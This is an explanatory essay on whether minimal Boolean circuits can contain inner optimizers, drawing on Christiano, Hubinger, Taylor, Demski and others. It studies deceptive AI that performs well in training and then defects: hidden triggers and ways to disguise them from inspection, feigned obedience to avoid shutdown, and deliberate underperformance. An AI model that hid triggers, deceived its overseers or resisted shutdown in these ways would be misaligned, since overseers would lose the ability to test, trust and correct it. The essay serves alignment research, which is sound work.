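# Whether minimal circuits for a task can contain inner optimizers

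## What is the question, and why was it asked?

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into output bits. A minimal circuit for a task has the fewest gates of any circuit that does the task to some stated standard. In May 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether such a circuit could be an optimizer with a goal of its own, doing the task only because that serves its goal. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and an optimizer of this kind could pass every test while pursuing something else. Christiano suspected that a minimal circuit could not be such an optimizer. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that it could, if learning is ever the way to do a task that takes the fewest gates.

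### Gates, size and depth

Three kinds of gate are enough to build any circuit. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the time the circuit takes if gates work in parallel.

The smallest circuit for a task may not be the fastest, because reducing a circuit's depth can require more gates. The schoolbook way to add two binary numbers uses few gates, but the carry has to pass through every position in turn. Faster adders work out the carries in parallel, which takes extra gates.

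A task has a smallest circuit if its input length is fixed and some function can meet the required standard. Every function of n bits has a circuit, because gates can implement a lookup table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ inputs. Gate counts are whole numbers, so some circuit has the lowest count, though several may tie.

The majority of three bits a, b and c is 1 when at least two of them are 1. The plain way to write it is (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c), which takes five gates. Rearranging gives (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)), which takes four.

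Three AND and OR gates cannot compute the majority of a, b and c. They have six input slots, and two of the gates must feed another gate, so at most four slots are left for the bits. At least two of the bits therefore enter the circuit only once, and two such bits must meet at a single gate. But majority is the AND of any two bits when the third is 0 and their OR when the third is 1, and one gate cannot be both.

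### Running time and description length

A short program can correspond to an enormous circuit because programs have loops and circuits do not. For example, if a program scrambles a number by a fixed rule 10 times, changing the 10 to 1000000000 adds only eight characters to the program. In a circuit, every repetition needs its own copy of the gates, so the circuit grows a hundred million times larger unless the rule has a shortcut.

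Description length is the length of the shortest program that produces a behaviour, however long that program takes to run. Circuit size does reflect running time, because a program that runs for T steps on inputs of a given length converts into a circuit with somewhat more than T gates. It also reflects the amount of stored data. A table of a million random answers needs a great many gates, even though a program could look up any one entry quickly.

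A small circuit always has a fairly short description, because it can be described by listing its gates and wires. But a short description puts no useful limit on how much computation the thing it describes will do. Much of the disagreement about minimal circuits comes from treating "small" (few gates) and "simple" (a short description) as the same property.

### What minimality leaves out

Suppose the training set contains only the three-bit inputs whose first two bits agree. These are four of the eight possible inputs, and in each the majority equals the first bit. The smallest circuit that gives the right answer on all four is a wire from the first input to the output, with no gates.

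On the four inputs left out of training, the correct answer is the third bit, and the wire gets two of them wrong. A wire from the second input also passes training with no gates, but it gets the other two wrong. These two minimal circuits therefore disagree on every input outside training, and the gate count gives no reason to prefer either.

The same thing happens at any scale. Minimality removes whatever is not used in training, so behaviour on other inputs is whatever the smallest circuit happens to produce. This failure to generalize can be serious, but it is quite different from the failure Christiano had in mind, because a bare wire has no goal and does no search.

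### Inner optimizers

An optimizer, as usually defined, is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. This definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019). It depends on a system's internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer searched through possible caps for one that works.

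Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its parameters for ones that perform well. The trained network is usually a collection of tuned rules, but it might itself run a search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. In that case there are two optimizers, an outer one that did the training and an inner one that the training produced. Programmers write only the outer optimizer's objective, and the inner optimizer's is whatever objective happened to yield good performance during training.

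Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a maze in which every door is red. The outer search rewards reaching a door, so an inner optimizer that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. The wire in the majority example also goes wrong outside training, but it isn't aiming at anything. A competent search for the wrong thing can do far more damage than a fixed rule that misfires, and the damage grows as the search becomes more capable.

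Christiano's question involves a hypothetical outer search that goes through all circuits in order of size and stops at the first one that meets the standard. This search would be infeasible for any interesting task, but it isolates the preference for fewer gates from the quirks of real training methods.

The idea is older than its current names. Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, in *Mesa-Optimization*, trace a version of it to a message Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list in December 2003. The term "optimization daemon" came from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, in about 2016. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses the human species as its standard example. Natural selection optimized DNA for replication and in one case produced brains that do their own planning. The brains' goals at first aligned with reproductive fitness but later stopped doing so reliably.

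Christiano used the word "daemon" too. Hubinger and colleagues dropped it because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and so sounded anthropomorphic. They proposed "mesa-optimizer" instead, from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". The concept has never quite fit into machine learning. Richard Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) lists it among the ideas that made it hard for alignment researchers to talk to mainstream machine learning researchers.

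### Why Christiano asked

An ordinary way to make predictions is to search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then rely on it in the future. Christiano worried that the search might return an inner optimizer that predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may no longer have that reason to predict well, and may instead choose its outputs to pursue its own ends. Christiano did not claim to know that this would happen. But he wanted a strong argument that alignment is solved, not just a method that seems to work, so not knowing was already a problem.

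Christiano was fairly convinced that the problem is real for one method, Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that no computer could carry out in full. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and predicts by a weighted vote among them. A program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, regardless of how long the program takes to run.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that builds on an argument of Christiano's, considers three programs that could predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. The second simulates the whole universe from its beginning and locates the typing within it. The second program needs vastly more computation, but it may well be shorter, because the starting state of a universe may be easier to specify than the present state of one small part of it. The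 third simulates a different and simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Those inhabitants might care what happens in our universe, which would give them a reason to predict accurately until an important decision depends on them, and then to skew the answer.

Specifying a universe that gives rise to such inhabitants takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes, by the essay's rough estimate. An important prediction would have to take in about a million bytes of information anyway, so specifying their universe adds little to the total length. These figures are guesses. One objection to the argument is that simulating other universes would use computing power that the inhabitants could devote to things they value.

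Another objection is that a predictor that is accurate for a while and then starts making false predictions should be longer than one that stays accurate, because its program has to specify the switch. The essay's reply is that the program doesn't have to specify it, because the simulation's inhabitants work out the strategy themselves as the simulation runs. Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize that computation, but a circuit would need extra gates to perform it.

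Christiano attributed the problem to "too much compute" and guessed that it would disappear if one selected purely for computational efficiency. The intuition is that a smaller circuit could skip any reasoning an inner optimizer does about whether to perform well. The question then became, "Can the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem be a daemon?" Christiano's example was the smallest circuit that predicts Christiano's own behaviour to some level of accuracy.

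Others had already considered similar questions. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens may supply a rocket that flies well but also carries robots that serve alien interests. In the toy model in Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, this trick works only if the aliens have access to a logical fact that the agent lacks. An agent that could observe everything the aliens observe would ignore their message and choose the best design itself. A follow-up, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, considered efficient agents instead of idealized ones, which is close to the question about minimal circuits.

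Christiano's post moves from "the fastest way" to solve a problem to the smallest circuit that solves it, which is a different standard. A year later, Hubinger and colleagues covered both with a conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither a minimal-depth nor a minimal-size circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimizer. They reasoned that a penalty on description length favours inner optimizers, while a penalty on time leads the outer search to compute results in advance and build them in.

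One of their examples shows how a preference for short programs differs from a preference for small circuits. Suppose training contains a single long maze and the task is to output a path through it. Listing every turn takes a long program, while a general maze solver takes a short one, so a preference for short programs may select the solver, which is a search process. A preference for small circuits would instead favor storing the path. A circuit that always outputs the same path needs no gates, if constant 0s and 1s don't count as gates, while a solver needs gates for every step of its search. A single maze is an easy case for the conjecture, since there is only one answer to store. Hubinger's own argument for the opposite conclusion appeared three months later.

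Christiano acknowledged that the question has little importance in itself. Almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favor short descriptions. Neural networks, for example, often reuse one set of parameters in many places, which keeps the description short without reducing the computation. A proof about gate counts would therefore not apply directly to these procedures. Christiano still thought the question was worth working on because it resembles more important problems and people have unusually strong intuitions about it, so an answer would probably require concepts that are useful elsewhere.

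Christiano would have welcomed a proof that minimal circuits are safe, but thought it would be "even more interesting" to find that they can be inner optimizers. Failing either, someone might state the general worry about inner optimizers precisely enough to show that it does not apply to minimal circuits. That would remove the known reason for concern without proving that the circuits are harmless. Christiano expected the definitions to be the hardest part, harder than dealing with the possibility that an inner optimizer's workings are too scrambled for any efficient procedure to simplify.

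Christiano asked the question as part of a larger project to find out whether "prosaic AGI" could be aligned, meaning human-level AI built with known methods and no new insight into the nature of intelligence. Inner optimizers were one of the main open questions about whether that was feasible. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published a history of the alignment field in August 2026. Its opening post, *What just happened?*, links to Christiano's question but does not discuss it. Ngo does single out the broader idea that learned policies can have goals separate from their training objectives, as an insight so important that its novelty is now hard to appreciate. In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that events have vindicated Christiano's expectation of prosaic AGI, but complains that the field then largely gave up looking for deep scientific understanding and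 turned to improving the systems it already had.

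## Why might the smallest circuit have no room for an inner optimizer?

Christiano suspected that minimal circuits are safe because he thought an inner optimizer wastes gates. For every input, the optimizer in *Open question* has to reason about whether to predict well, and throughout training it concludes "yes". A circuit with the "yes" built in would be smaller and could never decide to predict badly.

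A second intuition is that an optimizer which predicts accurately must contain the computation needed for accurate prediction. That computation should itself be a smaller circuit that could do the task without the rest of the optimizer. Nobody needs to know how to find it, however scrambled the optimizer's workings are, because the smallest circuit for the task is by definition no larger than any such circuit that could be extracted from an optimizer.

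Both intuitions are about downstream inner optimizers, which do the task well because success serves some further goal. They are much weaker for upstream inner optimizers, whose own goals lead them to perform well without reasoning about whether to perform.

### What a smallest circuit cannot contain

Part of the first intuition has a short proof. In a minimal circuit, every gate is 0 on some training input and 1 on another. Suppose instead that some gate had the same value, say 0, on every training input. We could delete it and feed a constant 0 to whatever read its output. On training inputs, every remaining gate would receive the same values as before, so the circuit's outputs would stay the same. The new circuit would have one gate fewer, so the original wasn't minimal.

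Replacing a gate with a constant usually removes more than one gate. An AND gate with a constant 0 as input always outputs 0, and one with a constant 1 passes on its other input. OR gates simplify in a similar way, and a NOT gate turns one constant into the other. Every gate that read the deleted gate's output can therefore be deleted too, along with any gates that fed only the deleted gate.

For an example, take the four-gate circuit for the majority of a, b and c, and add two more input bits, s and t, which are never both 1 in training. The right answer is still the majority of a, b and c. This six-gate circuit passes training with a hidden trigger:

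((a AND b) OR (s AND t)) OR (c AND (a OR b))

When s and t are both 1, the circuit outputs 1 whatever the other bits are. But s AND t is 0 on every training input, so a constant 0 can replace the AND gate, and the OR gate it feeds then does nothing. Removing both gates leaves the original four, without the trigger.

Part of the second intuition has a similar proof. If two gates agree on every training input, the later one is redundant, because whatever reads it can read the earlier one instead. So if an inner gate already has the right answer on every training input, it can serve as the output, and every gate after it can be removed. A minimal circuit therefore never computes the right answer at one gate and then uses more gates to determine whether to output it. For answers several bits long, the same holds for each bit.

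An optimizer's knowledge may not be laid out so conveniently, but a weaker bound still applies. Suppose a self-contained block of 10,000 gates computes enough that 50 more gates could read off the right answer. Those 10,050 gates can do the task alone, so a minimal circuit that includes the block has at most 50 gates outside it. Those remaining gates could still implement reasoning about goals, but only if that takes no more gates than reading off the answer directly. The two intuitions support no stronger conclusion without a further assumption about how optimizers work.

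These proofs require the standard to depend only on the circuit's outputs in training. If the standard tolerates mistakes, even more gates can be removed. Suppose the standard is 95% accuracy, a circuit scores 97%, and one of its gates departs from its usual value on 1% of training inputs. Fixing that gate at its usual value changes at most 1% of the outputs, so the smaller circuit still passes. Minimizing the circuit can therefore also remove parts that are rarely used, including those that handle rare but important cases.

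### The cost of checking for training

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, from September 2019, Hubinger considers an optimizer that performs well until training selects it and defects afterwards. Such an optimizer has to keep checking whether training has ended, which takes time that an aligned program doesn't need. Strong selection for speed might therefore favour the aligned program.

Hubinger's own objection about learning aside, this hope depends on how one measures speed. Hubinger treats the fastest program as a minimal circuit. If "minimal" means fewest gates, the proof above rules out any check that has its own gate and always gives the same result in training.

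If "smallest" means least depth, the check can survive. The six-gate circuit above has a depth of three, the same as the plain majority circuit. In the plain circuit, a AND b is ready after the first step but isn't needed until the third, so the trigger can be added in between without increasing the depth. No circuit of depth two can compute the majority of three bits, since it would have at most three gates. The six-gate circuit therefore has the least possible depth and still contains a hidden trigger. Selecting for low depth doesn't rule out a check that finishes before the useful work does.

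The argument also doesn't cover every dangerous circuit. Hubinger counts a model's behaviour as deceptive if the model generalizes so badly that it produces a "malign failure". A circuit could fail in this way without checking whether it is in training, so it wouldn't need the extra circuitry that the check requires.

### Where a bad disposition could hide

Adam Jermyn's *Training Trace Priors* (2022) proposed looking for unused gates directly, by recording every gate's value during training and penalizing circuits whose gates hardly ever vary. A gate that training never exercised is a natural place to hide a trigger. The first version favoured gates that are 0 and 1 equally often, which would penalize an image classifier for having separate gates for recognizing dogs if dogs were rare in training. The revised version requires only that each gate take each value some minimum number of times.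 A minimal circuit always meets this requirement if the minimum is one.

Jermyn expected these rules to help only slightly, mainly because the location of a check can change with the input. A circuit might consist of many copies of one block, each of which runs one line of a stored program. If the program has loops, the number of iterations depends on the input, so different blocks run the line that checks for training on different inputs. Because each block runs other lines the rest of the time, the outputs of all its gates can vary even though the check always gives the same result.

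This would defeat gate-by-gate inspection, but it would not get the check into a smallest circuit. If every run of the program includes the check, deleting that line shortens each run by one step, so the circuit needs one fewer block. One of Jermyn's readers suggested a cruder disguise, a network with two mirror-image halves that chooses between them at random, so that each neuron is active half the time. Jermyn replied that this doubles the size, which is easy to penalize, and was more worried about disguises that add only a few gates. A mild penalty on size might allow those, but exact minimality rules out even one unnecessary gate.

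The harder case is a disposition that has no dedicated machinery. Another of Jermyn's readers imagined an AI trained only on sums of two single digits in ascending order, such as 2 + 5, that then correctly adds 10 and 2. It may be running the procedure that worked in training on a new input, so no dormant mechanism has to switch on. Harmful behaviour could arise in the same way.

An optimizer could score each possible output by how well it serves the optimizer's goal, then pick the highest. In training, the right answer always scores highest, but outside training the same gates may favour a wrong one. The constant-gate proof doesn't apply to this optimizer, because no gate holds the conclusion "yes, predict well" and the gates that compute and compare the scores vary from input to input. Under the weaker bound, it can appear in a minimal circuit only if scoring the outputs takes no more gates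 than reading off the right answer. That seems unlikely if the scores involve long chains of reasoning about the world, but this is a guess about circuit size that nobody has proved.

Minimality can also remove the parts that would have kept a circuit safe, because a safeguard that never operates in training can be deleted just as a trigger can. Suppose the designers want a circuit to output 1 only when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. The usual circuit, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), has four gates. If the two bits are never both 1 in training, then a AND b is always 0, and the deletions leave a single OR gate. That gate takes both values in training, so it passes Jermyn's test, but it wrongly outputs 1 when both bits are 1, an error the deleted gates would have prevented.

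One reader of Christiano's post noticed that the removal argument doesn't depend on the process having a bad goal. Even a process whose goal really is to predict well using little computation will include some machinery for adapting to new surroundings, and that machinery can be removed once its predictions have settled down. I think the argument counts against adaptability in general, and against inner optimizers only because they are adaptable.

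### An adviser with a secret

Christiano linked the second intuition to Jessica Taylor's earlier work on agents that consult simulated advisers. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (February 2017) uses a toy model to specify what an adviser would need in order to cheat an agent that wants a rocket.

A rocket design is a string of bits. A hash function scrambles the string, and the rocket works if the scrambled result starts with 100 zeros. With a good hash function, the only known way to find such a string is to try about 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or roughly a million trillion trillion. Checking a proposed design takes one calculation. The first bit of the design marks whether the rocket is treacherous, meaning it serves the adviser's values instead of the agent's.

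The agent prefers an honest rocket, but it would rather have a treacherous one that works than one that doesn't. It knows no working designs. The adviser knows two, one honest and one treacherous, and sends the treacherous one. The agent checks the hash and finds that the rocket will work but is treacherous. It has no hope of finding another working design, so it builds the rocket.

Taylor assumes that both follow causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. An agent that could commit in advance to rejecting treacherous designs might do better, because the adviser would then gain nothing by sending one.

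Taylor found the agent's ignorance odd because the agent is running the simulation, so in principle it could learn every fact that the adviser works out. Yet some well-studied algorithms do have this problem. A logical inductor, for example, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by running a market among trading programs. Some of these programs work out a fact before the market does, and at first the market can learn it only through their trades.

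Taylor suggested that a better algorithm could learn from every fact computed during its own execution. The main obstacle would be a subject where the most efficient way to reason is to simulate agents with different values, and where the algorithm has no direct way to use what those agents know. A commenter thought the algorithm could probably extract this knowledge, but that doing so would conflict with running efficiently.

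Christiano called the circuit question "an easy version of the problem", and it is very easy to answer for this rocket. Both working designs appear on wires inside the simulated adviser, so a smaller circuit could output the honest one directly. An even smaller circuit would have a working design built in, and would need no gates if constants don't count toward circuit size. Finding that design might take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, but Christiano's hypothetical outer search has unlimited time.

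But the treacherous design also needs no gates, so if the standard requires only that the rocket work, the outer search may stop at either design. Minimality removes the adviser but gives no reason to avoid the adviser's rocket. Ruling out that rocket requires a standard that excludes treachery. This is simple here because treachery is a single visible bit, but in a real rocket it could be anywhere in the design.

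### Agents that need defences

Less than two weeks later, Taylor partly retreated, arguing in a follow-up that idealized agents may be able to learn everything their parts know, but that maximally efficient agents probably can't. These efficient agents will contain inner optimizers and use some of their resources to defend against them, much as an animal uses some of its energy on an immune system.

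Taylor pictured an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and subagents with narrower goals below it, each with subagents of its own. At every level, a subagent's goal may become corrupted. But an inner optimizer that takes over has the same problem, since its own subagents may turn against it. Unless takeovers continue forever, the process must end with some agent whose defences work. Taylor took this as a reason to think some defences are compatible with maximal efficiency. Cancer is a rough analogy. It can take over a whale, but it can't feed itself at sea, and anything that could live as a whale does would also have to resist cancer.

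The resources needed for defence might still add up. Taylor imagined the world devoting 10% more resources to security against nations, each nation devoting 10% more to security against cities, and so on down to the parts of a cell. If those increases compound, five levels raise the total by about 61%. With enough levels, the slowdown would exceed any fixed factor.

Christiano replied that inner optimizers might themselves contain inner optimizers, and so on without end. A sophisticated agent could accept being taken over sometimes, because on average it would gain as much by taking over others. And if the overhead of defence grows with the logarithm of a system's complexity, efficient agents might all drift towards whatever mix of values efficient inner optimizers tend to have. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, would then probably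 be false. Christiano doubted that the overhead would be ruinous in practice, but thought it would be "a dealbreaker for any attempt to prove asymptotic efficiency".

Another commenter wasn't convinced that good minds have this problem, because the brain's visual system is powerful and never seems to try to take over.

For minimal circuits, I don't think Taylor's second argument overturns the first. An efficient agent needs defences because it relies on parts it hasn't fully examined. Christiano's outer search tests every complete circuit on every training input, so a circuit fails if an inner attack spoils its training outputs. A defence that never operates in training would be constant on those inputs, so a minimal circuit would not include it. A defence that does operate in training implies an attacker, and a smaller circuit could do without both, unless the attacker also does useful work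 that nothing smaller could do. That exception is important because Taylor worried that untrustworthy subagents might be the most efficient way to do some tasks.

### Searching for an answer or storing it

In July 2018, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, tried to reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on speed priors. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) describes these as probability distributions that give little weight to strings that are hard to compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the original speed prior in 2002. In the version Demski used, a program L bits long that runs for T steps has a penalty of L + log₂T bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. Doubling the running time therefore reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program's length.

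Suppose the answer to a problem is 40 bits long. A program that stores the answer uses 40 bits to do so. A program that tries all the possibilities needs about 2⁴⁰ steps, which also count as 40 bits on a logarithmic scale. Searching is therefore slightly worse, because it also requires instructions for generating and checking candidates.

A smarter search would use built-in knowledge to narrow the possibilities. Demski assumed that k bits of knowledge can shorten a search by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Ten bits would then leave 2³⁰ possibilities, for a total of 10 + 30, or 40 bits again. On this assumption, an intelligent search can never have more weight than a program that just contains what the search would find. Demski called the assumption "very fake" and hoped only that it might inspire real mathematics. Even if it held, it would show only that inner optimizers are no more likely than the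 alternative, which is not very reassuring.

A reply gave systems of linear equations as a case where a little knowledge shortens the search far more than Demski's assumption allows. With 1,000 unknowns, each 0 or 1, brute force has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities to try, which counts as 1,000 bits. Storing the solution also takes 1,000 bits. But Gaussian elimination, the standard method of combining equations to remove one unknown at a time, takes on the order of a billion steps. That counts as about 30 bits, plus the length of a short program that works for any number of unknowns.

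The reply conceded that the assumption is more plausible for NP-hard problems, a class for which no fast general method is known. But if intelligence were like that, no method of building an intelligent agent would beat brute force, and human-level AI would probably be very far off. Years of rapid progress since then suggest this is a poor model of intelligence.

The trade-off is also different in a circuit, where doubling the work roughly doubles the number of gates. For a single fixed answer, this makes Demski's conclusion much stronger, because trying 2⁴⁰ possibilities takes more than a trillion gates while storing the answer takes none. When the answer depends on the input, however, storing every answer can become impractical. A system of 100 equations in 100 unknowns takes 10,100 bits to write down, so a full lookup table would have 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ rows, while a circuit for Gaussian elimination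 needs perhaps a few million gates.

If training covers all such linear systems, the smallest circuit has to compute its answers. It still needn't be an optimizer, because Gaussian elimination computes the solution directly, without generating and scoring candidates. This is roughly what Christiano's first intuition would suggest. Demski's own doubt was about harder tasks, where a general reasoner about consequences might fit in a smaller circuit than a huge collection of rules.

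## Which counterexamples does that argument face?

The most important early objection came from Wei Dai, who had raised a version of the worry about inner optimizers in 2003. In the comments on *Open question*, where Christiano attributes the inner optimizers in Solomonoff induction to too much computing power, Dai pointed out that human evolution seems to have the opposite problem. Humans whose only goal was to maximize inclusive fitness (roughly, the number of copies of their genes they pass on, including through relatives) would have lacked the brainpower to work out how to do it. Instead, humans evolved goals such as eating tasty food and making friends, which raised fitness in their ancestors' environment.

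Dai then imagined the smallest circuit that does as well as a human at spreading its genes in some range of environments. It would probably pursue food and allies directly, because working out each time that they help spread its genes would take extra gates. In a different environment, it would keep pursuing them even if they no longer helped, so it would be an inner optimizer.

Christiano argued that a minimal circuit can skip instrumental reasoning. Dai's circuit skips it too, but it leaves out the reasoning that connects food to fitness, so food becomes the goal.

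### Why a limited agent may do better with the wrong goal

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). Their agent has one choice to make, such as whether to eat something. Eating leads to success, meaning surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p, and not eating leads to it with probability q. The agent sees only noisy signals of p and q and must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate. Evolution gives the agent some utility for success and can also give it some utility for the act of eating.

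Except by coincidence, valuing success alone is best only if the agent processes its information perfectly. For example, suppose that when the agent thinks eating will lower its chance of success by five percentage points, eating actually has no effect on average. If the agent values only success, it will refuse meals it should accept. Valuing eating as much as a five-percentage-point increase in its chance of success corrects the mistake.

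Better knowledge would also correct it, but knowledge takes up space. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits in a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what people know about nutrition would fill thousands. A sense of taste makes most of that knowledge unnecessary. A circuit would need gates to store those thousands of pages, so this part of the argument applies to circuits too.

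Another part of Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation doesn't apply to Christiano's outer search. They also think evolution struggles to build in such knowledge because it works by trial and error, whereas Christiano's search tries every circuit. One of Christiano's readers had the same doubt about Dai's example: evolution may have settled on indirect goals because its search is limited, not because they work better. The reader also guessed that goals account for almost none of a brain's size. Even if that is right, Dai's example may still hold, because a difference of one gate is enough to decide which circuit is smallest.

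Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a similar idea on artificial agents. Their simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions it needs eight steps to reach the worm. If it plans only three steps ahead and values only worms, it has no reason to prefer any direction when the worm is farther away than that, so it wanders at random.

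For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues looked for the reward that led the bird to eat the most worms. The reward could include a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. The bonus made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all or to one that could plan eight steps ahead. At depths in between, it helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

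In a second experiment, the bird could plan with no practical limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. A bird that valued only worms ate about one every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. With the best reward the researchers found, which weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, the bird ate one every 13 steps. If the worms began appearing in one fixed place, this bird would probably keep visiting the empty corridors.

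Both results support half of Dai's claim, that the designer's own goal may not be the best one to give an agent that has to plan with limited resources. Dai's example also needs planning to be the smallest way to do the task. Neither result is about gates, so they leave that open. The smallest circuit for the first worm task would hardly plan at all, because a few fixed rules can guide a bird to a worm it can see.

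### Upstream and downstream inner optimizers

Christiano accepted Dai's point and distinguished two kinds of inner optimizer for a task X. An upstream inner optimizer pursues something that leads to X on the training inputs, as eating leads to having children. A downstream inner optimizer pursues something that X leads to. Its goal might be to survive training, with doing X well as the means. Christiano thought real cases could be a complicated mixture of the two.

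Christiano said the original argument plausibly applies only to downstream optimizers. A downstream optimizer reasons from its goal back to X, and then from X back to an action, so a smaller circuit could skip the first step and start from X. An upstream optimizer reasons from a goal such as food back to an action without considering X, and this chain of reasoning is already shorter than one that starts from X. Pressure for fewer gates should therefore work against downstream optimizers, but it may favour upstream ones when their goals are easier to compute than X.

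Christiano considered upstream optimizers much more likely but also much easier to deal with. Designers can test the system in a broad range of situations and look for any where its goal no longer leads to what they want. A downstream optimizer is harder to test because it is looking for the first chance to defect without getting caught. Its own growing power may trigger the defection, and designers can't easily prevent that growth.

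Dai was less reassured, because developers may not know what to do if a test reveals a problem, and less careful projects may overtake them in the meantime. Christiano also hoped to retrain AI systems constantly, with each one preparing the next for the inputs it would soon face. Dai doubted that a system could predict those inputs in a world with adversaries.

Christiano replied that the difficult inputs are those that a system can recognize but testers can't produce, and that unpredictability alone isn't a problem. Christiano's example was a model that kills everyone if it receives an edict signed by the pope. Testers can't forge the signature, so they would need to find the signature check inside the model and see what the model does if the check passes.

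The constant-gate proof rules out this trap in a minimal circuit if a single gate holds the result of the check. This fits Christiano's suspicion that any upstream optimizers in minimal circuits may be "a much smaller problem", though he added that showing this would take much more understanding.

More recent work draws a similar distinction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts which motivations training will favour from how much the resulting actions help an AI gain influence once deployed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this model to describe three families of motivation that training favours most. Fitness-seekers want that influence itself, or something that leads directly to it. Schemers want something that the influence leads to. "Kludges" are combinations of more distant motives that together produce the favoured behaviour. Dai's circuit,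 with its separate desires for food and allies, looks most like a kludge.

A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* ranks the dangers much as Christiano did. The commenter thinks a fitness-seeker would probably behave in deployment much as it did in training, and regards misaligned schemers as close to the worst case.

### Can an upstream optimizer become a downstream one?

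Dai observed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute seemed more worried about upstream optimizers, and that Arbital's article discussed only that kind. Christiano thought people usually describe inner optimizers as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. If they stayed upstream, Christiano found it hard to see why testing in more situations wouldn't be enough.

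One commenter objected that this makes it sound as if the optimizer's goal changes. In the commenter's view, the goal stays the same. Pursuing it improves performance at first, but the goal and the task diverge as the optimizer pursues the goal harder.

Another commenter replied that this kind of failure would be manageable, because testers could see it happening, and described a worse one. An upstream optimizer notices that its makers are selecting for X. It infers that they will get rid of it if they catch it pursuing anything else, so it pursues X to survive. It passes every test, then acts against them after its release. Its goal stays the same here too, but its reason for doing X changes. The commenter admitted that this was a very rough model.

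A minimal circuit could hardly go through these stages during training. It has no loops and carries no memory from one input to the next, so it would have to infer from scratch on each input that it is being selected. If the upstream goal already produced good performance, a smaller circuit could omit this inference. An ordinary neural network, however, keeps changing during training, so it could contain an upstream optimizer early on and a downstream one later.

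The change could still happen to a minimal circuit after training. Suppose the circuit plans how to get food by predicting the consequences of its actions. If people would switch it off unless it looked obedient, the same planner might predict that looking obedient leads to the most food. This could happen even if every part of the circuit was in use during training. A minimal circuit would contain such a general planner only if the training task required one, which seems quite possible for a task as broad as living a human life. Christiano's optimism about testing then depends on finding the unintended goal before the circuit has a reason to hide it.

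The same two commenters also disagreed about whether a downstream optimizer would wait before pursuing its own goals. Suppose other systems reach 97% accuracy and the optimizer could reach 99%. One commenter thought it might settle for 98% and use the spare 1% of inputs for those goals, even during training, as employees sometimes do. The other expected it to deliver 99% until it had a chance to do something bigger.

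The 98% strategy fails in a minimal circuit if one gate marks the inputs to misuse. Fixing that gate at "no" would raise accuracy to 99% and make the circuit smaller, so the original circuit wasn't minimal. This argument wouldn't apply to an optimizer without such a gate.

### Tasks that contain an agent

Other readers offered counterexamples in which the task is to simulate or predict an agent.

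The simplest counterexample uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, and any computer program can be written as one. The task is to read a description of a Turing machine, 10¹⁰⁰ symbols long, and output the machine's complete state at each of its first 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The universe has far too few atoms to build a circuit for this task, but a smallest such circuit exists mathematically. If the input describes a machine that simulates a person, this minimal circuit will simulate the person too, including the person's goals.

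It matters that the task requires every step, because a circuit that only had to output the final state might find a shortcut that never represents the person's thoughts. But the person comes from the input, and the circuit would simulate a spreadsheet just as readily if given one. The person also can't corrupt the output, because the correct output is a record of what the person does. As the commenter who proposed this example intended, it shows that the claim is trivially false unless it excludes such tasks.

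In a more threatening example, someone plays a game repeatedly against an opponent and trains a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. The circuit may then contain a copy of an adversary, but the player trained it to predict one. So the commenter added that the opponent knows when training will end. Until then, the opponent imitates another agent that searches for a strategy whose best reply is easiest to exploit. The circuit learns to predict this agent, and the player wins by choosing the best replies. After training, the opponent exploits those replies and the player loses.

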